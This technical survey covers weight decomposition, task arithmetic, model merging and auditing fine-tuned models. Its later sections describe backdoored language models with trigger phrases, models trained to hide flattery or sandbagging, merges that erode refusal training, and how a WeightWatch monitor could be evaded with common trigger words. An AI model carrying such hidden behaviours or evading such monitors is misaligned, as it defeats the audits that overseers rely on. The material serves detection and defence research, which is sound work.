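One reason to decompose weights is that training changes only the weights, so whatever a network has learned must be stored there. Activations are only the results of applying the weights to an input. Goodfire, the company that led the work on VPD, compares activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading them does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

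A list of weight components isn't a complete explanation of a network, because functions such as ReLU act between the matrices and determine how the components combine. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they can trace which subcomponents influence which others, but not yet the exact function that connects them, so nobody could run their explanation as a program in place of the model.

Parameter decomposition also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. If it used all of them on every input, removing parts would not help to tell them apart. VPD's figure of 205 subcomponents per token, about 2% of those in use, supports the assumption, though with some loss of accuracy. A commenter on the Alignment Forum announcement doubted that transformers are sparse enough for this kind of explanation. The two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens fit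 the assumption poorly, since both are important on more than 96% of tokens. In the LessWrong discussion, one contributor did not know whether VPD could currently separate two circuits active on every token, although separating them should in theory lower the training loss.

Even if a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output on each input, they might not be its real mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a decomposition that has a separate component for each input in the dataset. Each component gives the right output for its input, and one leftover component makes the total match the original weights. Each input would need only one component, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works.

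VPD rules out such tables by requiring the output to stay nearly the same under any partial removal of the unimportant components. In practice, it only partly meets this requirement. The team measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful removal, the divergence was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, meaning the model's predictions had completely changed. The team doesn't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because a thorough search can exploit small amounts of noise from parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

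Another objection is that there may be no single correct decomposition. For the network with 100 functions, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD treated the matrix as one large component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey believe that SPD's decomposition is correct and that APD's result came from a poor choice of k. SPD also gave roughly one subcomponent per function when β3 was too high.

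For the language model, the team repeated VPD with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.28 for whole subcomponents and about 0.5 for their separate U and V vectors. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81, and those trained on the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a subcomponent that looks meaningful could still be useful for studying or editing the model, but we could not call it the mechanism that training produced.

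Although the method decomposes weights, it also depends on data, because it identifies the subcomponents that matter by running the network on a collection of inputs. Christensen and Smith used two sentences about athletes as inputs and could explain only a tiny part of GPT-2. They also had to change the training losses to stop the decomposition from using the idle weights for computations that the original model did not perform. If a model behaves differently only after a rare trigger phrase, and the phrase is missing from the inputs, nothing in the data leads parameter decomposition to separate the responsible weights from the rest.

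## Adding, subtracting and merging fine-tuned models

Model editors often skip the search for separate mechanisms and work with the whole weight difference that fine-tuning produces, without knowing what each part of it does. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this difference a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

To edit a model with weights θ, they add a multiple of the task vector:

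θ_new = θ + λ·τ

Adding λτ to the base model's weights gives back the fine-tuned model when λ = 1 and a partly fine-tuned model when λ is between 0 and 1. A negative λ moves the model away from the task. The value of λ is chosen by trying several on held-out data.

The fine-tuning step on the four-weight network gave the task vector (0.16, 0, 0.08, 0), which raised the output for x = 2 from 4 to about 4.83. Subtracting this vector from the base weights gives (0.84, −1, 1.92, 3) and lowers the output for x = 2 from 4 to about 3.23. Suppose a second fine-tuning run, on negative inputs, gives the task vector (0, −0.1, 0, 0.2), which raises the output for x = −2 from 6 to 7.04. If we add both task vectors to the base model, it returns about 4.83 for x = 2 and 7.04 for x = −2, so it has the full effect of both runs without being trained on both.

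### Subtracting and adding skills

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, such as recognising digits, traffic signs and satellite photographs. They then subtracted each task vector from the original model to make it forget that task, and used ImageNet to check for damage elsewhere. For comparison, they tried a random vector of the same size and gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its error on the task. The results for the largest model were:

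| Edit | Accuracy on the task to forget (average of eight) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but hardly changed accuracy on the target tasks, so the forgetting came from the direction of the edit, not its size.

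They used the same method to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. An automatic classifier labelled 4.8% of a thousand texts from the original model as toxic, but only 0.8% of a thousand from the edited one. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments worked less well, with 1.8% of texts labelled toxic and a perplexity of 17.2. According to *Task Vector Bases* (2025), researchers have since used subtraction against untruthful answers, social bias and hallucination.

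Ilharco and colleagues measured how well addition worked by dividing the edited model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned for it. Adding two task vectors to CLIP kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. The gains were much smaller when they tried to improve a language model with task vectors from other people's models. They searched 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, and the best task vectors raised average accuracy on four text tasks from 78.1% to 78.6%.

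Task vectors can also stand in for missing data. Suppose we have labelled Amazon reviews (positive or negative) but only unlabelled Yelp reviews. Ilharco and colleagues estimated the missing task vector as

τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)

where the "text" vectors come from training on the reviews without labels. For a small version of the language model T5, this gave 89.9% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 88.6% for a model trained only on labelled Amazon reviews and 91.1% for one trained on labelled Yelp reviews. With the large version, the analogy added only 0.1 points.

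### When addition works

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were usually close to perpendicular and suspected that this kept them from interfering with each other. Vectors for related tasks, such as classifying two sets of digit images, were more similar.

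But perpendicular changes can still affect the same behaviour. In the small network, (0.16, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.08, 0) are perpendicular, yet both raise the output for x = 2. What matters is which inputs each change affects. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define this condition as weight disentanglement. For two tasks with separate sets of inputs and any coefficients α₁ and α₂ in some range, it requires

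f(x; θ_base + α₁·τ₁ + α₂·τ₂) =
- f(x; θ_base + α₁·τ₁) if x belongs to task 1
- f(x; θ_base + α₂·τ₂) if x belongs to task 2
- f(x; θ_base) if x belongs to neither

The small network meets this condition for the task vectors (0.16, 0, 0.08, 0) and (0, −0.1, 0, 0.2), because one changes only the unit for positive inputs and the other only the unit for negative inputs. But this holds only near the base model. If we subtract the first task vector seven times, w1 becomes −0.12, so the first hidden unit starts to respond to negative inputs and the output for x = −2 rises from 6 to about 6.35. Similarly, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that adding a second task vector to CLIP rarely changed its predictions on the first task near the base model, but did so more often when the coefficients exceeded 1.

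This condition almost restates what it should explain, since a model that meets it is one in which task vectors don't interfere. Its main use is that we can measure it and compare it with other explanations. A popular one was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the outputs change in proportion:

f(x; θ_base + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_base) + τ·∇f(x; θ_base)

Here ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. If this approximation held, the effects of several task vectors would add up. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested it by replacing CLIP with the right-hand side. With all eight task vectors added, this replacement lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the real model relies on effects that the approximation leaves out.

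The approximation was still useful for editing. When the team fine-tuned the approximate model from the start, adding eight task vectors gave 76.5% accuracy instead of 71.4%. Subtraction cut accuracy on the target tasks to 10.9% instead of 24.0%, with about the same ImageNet accuracy. The advantage in addition was smaller for the largest model, at 88.5% against 85.1%. The edited model must also run in its approximate form, which takes somewhat more computation.

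Task vectors also depend heavily on the base model. If we add (0.16, 0, 0.08, 0) to the swapped copy of the small network, at (−1, 1, 3, 2), the output for x = 2 stays at 4 and the output for x = −2 drops from 6 to about 5.17. The update was meant to raise the output for x = 2, but it changes the wrong hidden unit because the units are in a different order. We therefore need to align separately trained networks before transferring task vectors between them, whereas fine-tunes of one base model usually keep their units in the same order.

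A shared starting point is not enough for adding task vectors to work if the starting network is untrained. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with Vision Transformers that started from random weights. Networks trained on single tasks averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. They conclude that weight disentanglement develops during pretraining, though they don't know how. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) suggests that the way task vectors are made may be a second source of disentanglement.

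### Contrastive weight steering

A task vector contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, including the topic and style of the training examples. This is a problem for anyone who wants to change only one trait. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, deal with this by fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy towards its opposite. They subtract the second copy from the first and add a multiple of the result to the model:

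d = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋

θ_new = θ + k·d

Suppose a base model has two weights, (1, 1). Fine-tuning it to be sycophantic, or to tell users what they want to hear, changes the weights to (1.4, 0.9), and fine-tuning it to do the opposite changes them to (0.8, 1.1). Subtracting the second result from the first gives the direction (0.6, −0.2). Subtracting half of this direction from the base model gives (0.7, 1.1), which should be less sycophantic, and adding half gives (1.3, 0.9), which should be more sycophantic.

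The two task vectors in this example are (0.4, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.1). Their average, (0.1, 0), is the change that both copies share, perhaps a tendency to write in the style of the training answers. This shared change cancels when we subtract one copy from the other. Subtracting only the sycophantic copy's task vector would also have removed some of it.

Fierro and Roger generate training data by asking a model simple questions under two system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. They then remove the prompts and use LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set of answers. The questions are deliberately narrow because the method is meant for situations where people can judge a model's behaviour only in cases much simpler than real use.

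They compared this with activation steering using persona vectors, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations during each forward pass. Weight steering changes the weights once and then needs no intervention while the model runs. Fierro and Roger tested both methods on questions unlike the ones used to build the directions:

- **Sycophancy.** Activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of answers and not only their tone.
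- **Sycophancy learned in fine-tuning.** They trained a model on maths problems in which the user suggested an answer that was always right, then tested it on problems in which the suggestion was always wrong. The two methods compared much as before, with weight steering ahead.
- **"Evilness".** They steered models towards unethical choices in multiple-choice questions. Weight steering carried over better to direct answers. When the model reasoned in writing first, activation steering more often led to a final answer that contradicted the reasoning, although the results depended a lot on the exact format.
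- **Refusal.** They trained a model never to refuse ordinary school maths problems, then tested whether it would refuse harmful requests phrased as maths problems. Weight steering towards refusal worked, while activation steering built from the same examples did not. Simply mixing refusal examples into the training data also worked surprisingly well.

Fierro and Roger report that weight steering often changed behaviour more strongly on unfamiliar questions before it damaged the model's general abilities. It also partly reversed the sycophancy and loss of refusals that fine-tuning had introduced, while keeping the task gains. But they checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, so they might have missed losses in other abilities, such as writing or long reasoning.

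The comparison also covers only one kind of activation steering. A commenter on their post tried weight steering on a model with 0.6 billion weights, to make authority count for less in its moral judgements. On the commenter's own score, weight steering did better than a carefully written prompt but worse than eight methods that steer activations. The commenter called this replication anecdotal and took the results for the other methods from a different, larger model, so the ranking is uncertain. The result is still a reason not to generalise from persona vectors to all activation steering.

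Fierro and Roger's intuition is that the method works because fine-tuning changes weights so little that the effects are roughly linear. In the CLIP experiments, however, task arithmetic got much worse when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues kept only the linear part of those effects, so this is probably at most part of the explanation.

### Using a direction to monitor training

A direction in weight space can also help judge the effect of later training. In the two-weight example, suppose someone fine-tunes the model on unrelated data and its weights move by (0.3, 0). The cosine similarity with the sycophancy direction (0.6, −0.2) is about 0.95, which would be a reason to suspect the model has become more sycophantic. If the weights had moved by (0.1, 0.3), the similarity would be zero.

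Fierro and Roger studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations too. They built "evil" directions in weight space, some from personality questions and some from emergent-misalignment datasets, and compared them with the weight changes in newly fine-tuned models. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished models trained on misalignment data from those trained on control data. The check doesn't require an input on which the model misbehaves, so it could in principle be used to detect misbehaviour that never appears during testing.

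Fierro and Roger call this evidence preliminary. A developer can't tell from a single, possibly unreliable number what is wrong or what to do about it. The direction may also capture only obvious misbehaviour that people know how to demonstrate, and miss subtler kinds. The method would fail if a model came to pursue bad goals through reasoning while it runs, without training having pushed its weights that way. They expect most serious misalignment to leave a trace in the weights before models reach that point, but they have not tested this. The method also requires a direction for a known trait, whereas a later section covers attempts to describe an unknown weight difference.

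### Averaging fine-tunes of one model

The simplest way to merge fine-tuned models is to average their weights. If n models share a base, then

average of θ₁, …, θₙ = θ_base + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n

so averaging is the same as adding all the task vectors with λ = 1/n.

Averaging works best when the models learned the same task. Engineers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with the best one, goes through the others in order of accuracy, and keeps each only if including it does not lower accuracy on held-out data. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with 72 different settings and tested the results on ImageNet and on five sets of less typical images, such as sketches:

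| Model | ImageNet | Less typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Combining all the models' outputs | 81.19% | 50.77% |

Combining the models' outputs requires running every model on every image, while a soup, which averages their weights, takes no more computation to run than one model. Wortsman and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from one base usually lie in the same low-error region, and that the most accurate point is often between them. A very high learning rate can move a model out of this region, and the greedy method can then leave that model out of the soup.

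### Sign conflicts and TIES

Averaging models fine-tuned for different tasks is harder because each task vector shrinks to a fraction of its size, and changes in opposite directions cancel. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) kept only the largest 20% of the changes in each task vector and reset the rest to zero, with almost no loss in performance across eleven tasks. Among these large changes, some weights still increased for one task and decreased for another. These sign conflicts appeared even with two models and became more common with each model added.

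TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", handles both problems. Suppose three models, A, B and C, have the task vectors below, and we keep the two largest changes in each.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| TIES | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

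Trimming leaves (0.6, 0, 0.5, 0) for A, (−0.4, 0.7, 0, 0) for B and (0.5, 0, 0, 0.6) for C. For each weight, TIES then adds up the positive and negative changes separately and keeps the sign with the larger total. For weight 1, the positive changes total 1.1 and the negative ones 0.4, so the sign is positive. TIES then averages only the remaining changes with that sign, which gives (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 for weight 1. The other weights each have only one change left, so they keep it at full size. As in task arithmetic, the user multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base model.

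After merging with TIES, the conflict over weight 1 may still damage model B's skill. Fine-tuning changed this weight by −0.4 in model B, but the merge changes it by +0.55.

With settings tuned on held-out data, TIES beat task arithmetic in all five of Yadav and colleagues' comparisons, but merged models still did much worse than separate models fine-tuned for each task. For T5-Large, the separate models averaged 88.8% on seven language tasks, compared with 76.9% for TIES and 73.3% for task arithmetic. Both merging methods nearly matched the separate models when combining two tasks, but got worse as the number of tasks grew.

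Another of their experiments suggests that choosing the wrong signs causes much of this loss. They trained one model on all eleven tasks together and used the signs of its task vector instead of those TIES had chosen. The merged model's average rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. This shows how much better a merge could do with the same task vectors, although the method isn't practical, because anyone who has the jointly trained model doesn't need a merged one.

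### Merging public language models

These experiments combined models that the researchers had trained for clearly separate tasks. Public fine-tunes are messier, with overlapping aims and varying quality. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion weights and collected twelve public fine-tunes of each. They merged random selections with six methods and tested the results on sixteen general benchmarks. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points, for five of the methods:

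| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Model Stock interpolates between the base model and the average of the fine-tuned models. TSV-Merge and Iso-C both use singular value decomposition. TSV-Merge uses it to make the main directions of different task vectors perpendicular, and Iso-C uses it to give every direction of the combined update equal strength.

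The gain from task arithmetic is small but interesting, because only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model, and overall the fine-tunes averaged 1.11 points below their base models. Averaging many of them apparently cancelled some of the damage and kept some of the improvements. The merged model also beat the best individual fine-tune for three of the four base models. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, no merge matched one exceptionally strong fine-tune.

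TIES changed little here, partly because Hitit and colleagues set its λ to 0.1 after preliminary tests, so only a tenth of the merged update was added to the model. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the base model than the other methods, and Hitit and colleagues think this caused the two methods' losses. That would fit the CLIP results, where task vectors interfered more at larger coefficients. The study measured general ability, so it doesn't show how well the merged models kept each fine-tuned model's special skill.

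Merging more models brings diminishing gains. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, for plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES, the improvement in prediction loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of models merged. In Hitit and colleagues' results, going from two to four models added about half a point, while going from ten to twelve added less than a tenth.

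### Whether merged models keep their safety training

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, and merging can weaken the resulting change in weights. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests this by averaging instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen with their base models in different proportions. As the share of the base model grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that this creates no new danger because the base model is already public. That may be true for someone looking for a harmful model, but a company that merges a model for its own customers could still lose safety training it expected to keep.

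Merging can also restore safety. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as medical questions, often makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) merges the models from before and after fine-tuning, and finds that the result often keeps both the new skill and the old safety. Plain averaging worked best for one Llama model but not for a Qwen model, and safety did not improve at all for some categories of harmful request. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only some layers. For Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on maths problems, this gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning alone and fewer harmful answers than the original chat model.

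The outcome is less predictable when the models come from different sources. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hammoud and colleagues that one unsafe model can compromise a merge with safe ones. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes examples in which a model made by simple merging gave technical hints in reply to harmful prompts and got worse at ordinary tasks.

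Choudhary and colleagues show that a merge can lose a safety skill even when both models had safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model, to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness. They fine-tuned another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the two with equal weight:

| Model | Correct harm grade | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
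|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Fine-tuned to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuned to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

DARE-TIES randomly drops part of each task vector and scales up the rest before applying TIES. All the merged models kept most of the refusal behaviour but lost nearly all the grading ability. Guessing among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, so scores this low suggest the merged models often gave no grade, perhaps because they refused instead.

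Choudhary and colleagues think the collapse was caused by the difference in size between the two task vectors. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector, and TIES kept the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of sign conflicts. The angle between the vectors alone would have suggested little interference, since their cosine similarity was only 0.011.

To test this, they retrained the refusal model on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, to match the grading model. Plain averaging and TIES still lost the grading skill, scoring 10.5% and 0.4%. DARE-TIES kept more of it, at 20.0%, but its refusal rate dropped to 29.2%. Size therefore seems to affect which skill survives, but may not be the whole explanation. They have not yet tried the more direct test of scaling the two original task vectors to the same length before merging. They also used equal weights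 in every merge, so another ratio might preserve more of both skills.

They also looked for the attention heads each model needed, by replacing each remaining head's output with its average and checking whether the model still worked. Between 49% and 65% of the heads the grading model needed were still necessary after merging, but the averaged weights inside them no longer did the same job, and no merged model graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly.

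## Finding what fine-tuning changed

People who merge task vectors usually know what each fine-tune was for, but an auditor may not. Suppose a company downloads a fine-tuned language model and its base model, but the developer has kept the training data private. Even if the fine-tuned model passes every test the company can think of, it could still contain a backdoor (or trojan), a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a certain trigger, such as a code word. The company can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, but it doesn't know which input would reveal the new behaviour.

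Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights of the four-weight network from (1, −1, 2, 3) to (1, −1, 2, 5). An auditor who tests only positive inputs will find no change. But the weight difference, (0, 0, 0, 2), shows that the network now responds more strongly to negative inputs. For x = −2, its output has risen from 6 to 10. Nobody can read the weight difference of a large language model this way, so researchers have looked for other ways to get the same kind of information.

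### Classifiers trained on clean and backdoored networks

The oldest approach treats the problem as another prediction from weights, with "clean" and "backdoored" as the labels. Some early versions looked for a specific sign of a backdoor. The final layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) found that in backdoored networks, the weights for the class that the trigger produces often have a clearly different distribution from those for the other classes. Their check requires no images or assumptions about the trigger. In *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, Hossain and Oates (2022) instead trained a classifier on general features extracted from the weights, for both image-classification and object-detection networks.

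Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained a simple classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored models. They first subtracted the weights of a reference model, aligned the models' hidden units, and selected and standardised the most useful weights. They reported that the method works "remarkably well" on many existing benchmarks from several domains.

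According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), this approach should work better on shallow networks, where a backdoor's effect on the weights is more concentrated. In deep networks, the change can be spread out and hard to see. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) points out that training a classifier typically requires a collection of clean and poisoned models. An auditor with one suspicious model must therefore build or find many similar ones and guess how an attacker would have poisoned them. As with accuracy prediction, the classifier may also rely on incidental differences between the clean and poisoned models, such as the length of training.

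When backdoors are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 public models have a backdoor, and a classifier catches 95% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. It will flag about 500 clean models along with nine or ten backdoored ones. The classifier also outputs only yes or no, so the auditor still won't know what any flagged model does.

Classifiers trained on more specific labels can give more specific answers. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts the attributes and performance of LoRA adapters without running the base model. It first uses two standard matrix decompositions to convert all the equivalent ways of storing an adapter's update to one form. But it, too, can only predict properties that someone has chosen in advance.

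### Singular directions as monitors

WeightWatch, the method introduced in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), requires only one fine-tuned model and its base. It takes the difference ΔW between the two models' weights in a layer and uses singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of terms of the form s·u·vᵀ.

Fine-tuning changes the layer's output by ΔW·a for an input activation a. The vectors u with the largest singular values are the directions in which this change can be greatest. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 from each of the two matrices in a transformer layer that write to the residual stream, for a total of 40 directions per layer. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. If a later input produces a similarity outside this range, the monitor flags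 the input and widens the range to include the new value.

Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and fine-tuning has added one term with s = 5, u = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 0, 1). The layer now adds (0, 3, 4) to the stream whenever the third number in its input is 1, which happens only after the trigger. Without the trigger, a typical activation might be (2, 1, 0), whose cosine similarity to u is 0.27. With the trigger, it becomes (2, 4, 4), and the similarity rises to 0.93. The auditor found u without knowing the trigger, but the monitor gives no alarm until someone uses the trigger.

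Removing the same direction from the activation can also block the behaviour. Subtracting the part of (2, 4, 4) that lies along u leaves (2, 0.64, −0.48), and doing the same to the activation without the trigger leaves the same vector.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored language models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They also tested three models that had undergone unlearning, in which developers try to make a model forget a topic or stop producing harmful content. For these three, the monitor was supposed to flag questions about the removed material. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary conversations the monitor flagged.

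| Model | Target cases flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, two trigger types | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, multiple triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Backdoor from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36.2% | 0.74% |
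| Unlearned harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The paper's text claims detection rates of 93% to 100% for all nine backdoor set-ups, but that range leaves out the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and presumably widened the normal range. Detection was much better when they repeated the experiment with other trigger words. An attacker could therefore benefit from choosing a trigger that people often type by accident, although such a backdoor would also be easier to discover.

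For the models with poisoned feedback, with false alarms limited to 2%, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while BEAT, a method that uses only a model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32%, depending on the model. Methods that look for unusual clusters in activations can need many triggered examples, and an auditor would normally have none. In one model, principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data, separated triggered from ordinary prompts when it had 313 triggered examples, but not when it had ten.

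The false alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more conversations. On each direction, the latest of n conversations has about a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% after about 256,000 conversations. The rate was already below 1% in most tests, but even 0.5% would mean 5,000 alerts a day for a service with a million daily conversations. Alerts also need prompt attention, because each one widens the range and a second use of the same trigger might then pass unnoticed.

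Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to discover unknown behaviours before deployment. They ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and collected the ones with the most extreme similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then briefly described what those conversations had in common. Qwen had 26 directions associated with emoji, while the other two had one and two. When they gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. To their knowledge, nobody had documented Qwen's frequent use of emoji before.

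The search also found no direction with a political description, although between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples concerned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much. They also acknowledge that such a search cannot find a backdoor unless its trigger occurs in the conversations.

Checking which words a direction makes more likely would be a more convenient way to read its meaning, because it requires no conversations. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on three adapters trained for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first for at least one direction in some layer. With so many directions to choose from, an auditor could find support for almost any guess about what an adapter had learned.

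### Training a model to describe its own changes

The fine-tuned model can also describe its own changes. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as answering any plain-language question about how a fine-tuned model differs from its base. Simply asking the model rarely works, so the paper's method, diff interpretation tuning, trains a LoRA adapter that makes the model answer correctly.

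They first make many fine-tunes M1, M2, … of one base model, each with a known change, and write the correct answer y to a question q about each. They then train a single adapter A to minimise

average over i of −log P(yᵢ | qᵢ; Mᵢ with A added)

Only A changes during this training. To audit a new fine-tune of the same base, they add A to it and ask the question.

In the main experiment, each fine-tune made the model talk about a hidden topic, such as basketball, but only if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these fine-tunes as rank-1 LoRA adapters. They used 4,660 for training and 100, with different topics, for testing. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on a hundred news stories about the same event and asked for the headline, which appeared in none of the stories. Another language model scored the answers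 from 1 to 5 for similarity to the truth:

| Adapter | Topics, Qwen3-4B | News, Qwen3-4B | Topics, Gemma3-4B | News, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None, model asked directly | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The topic adapter worked without the trigger, a secret code. Asking the fine-tuned model 20 ordinary questions and having another model guess the topic from its answers scored 1.38. This method matched the adapter only when the questions included the code. The adapter scored 4.66 on models triggered by an invisible character, a type of trigger absent from its training. It worked on LoRA fine-tunes of higher rank and, less reliably, on models whose weights had all been fine-tuned.

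But each adapter was almost useless on the other's task. Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training set. The scores are also weak evidence about false alarms, because every test model had a hidden topic and the question assumed there was one.

The adapters also failed to find triggers. When the team trained them to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, they got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models. Goel and colleagues think this may be a harder problem, and compare it to a program that prints "yes" only if a cryptographic hash of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes prints "yes", but not which input makes it do so, because the hash is practically impossible to reverse.

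### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and to much more varied training. They made nearly 700 fine-tunes in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful roleplay and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). After the initial training, they added a stage that rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones.

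The main test of the introspection adapter was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests, that were also trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with one auditing tool at a time and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that used a model's internals.

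The adapter also gave useful but incomplete answers about three other kinds of model:

- Nine models answered harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally otherwise. A summary of the adapter's answers, limited to five guesses, identified the willingness to help with harmful requests 57.8% of the time. It never mentioned the cipher.
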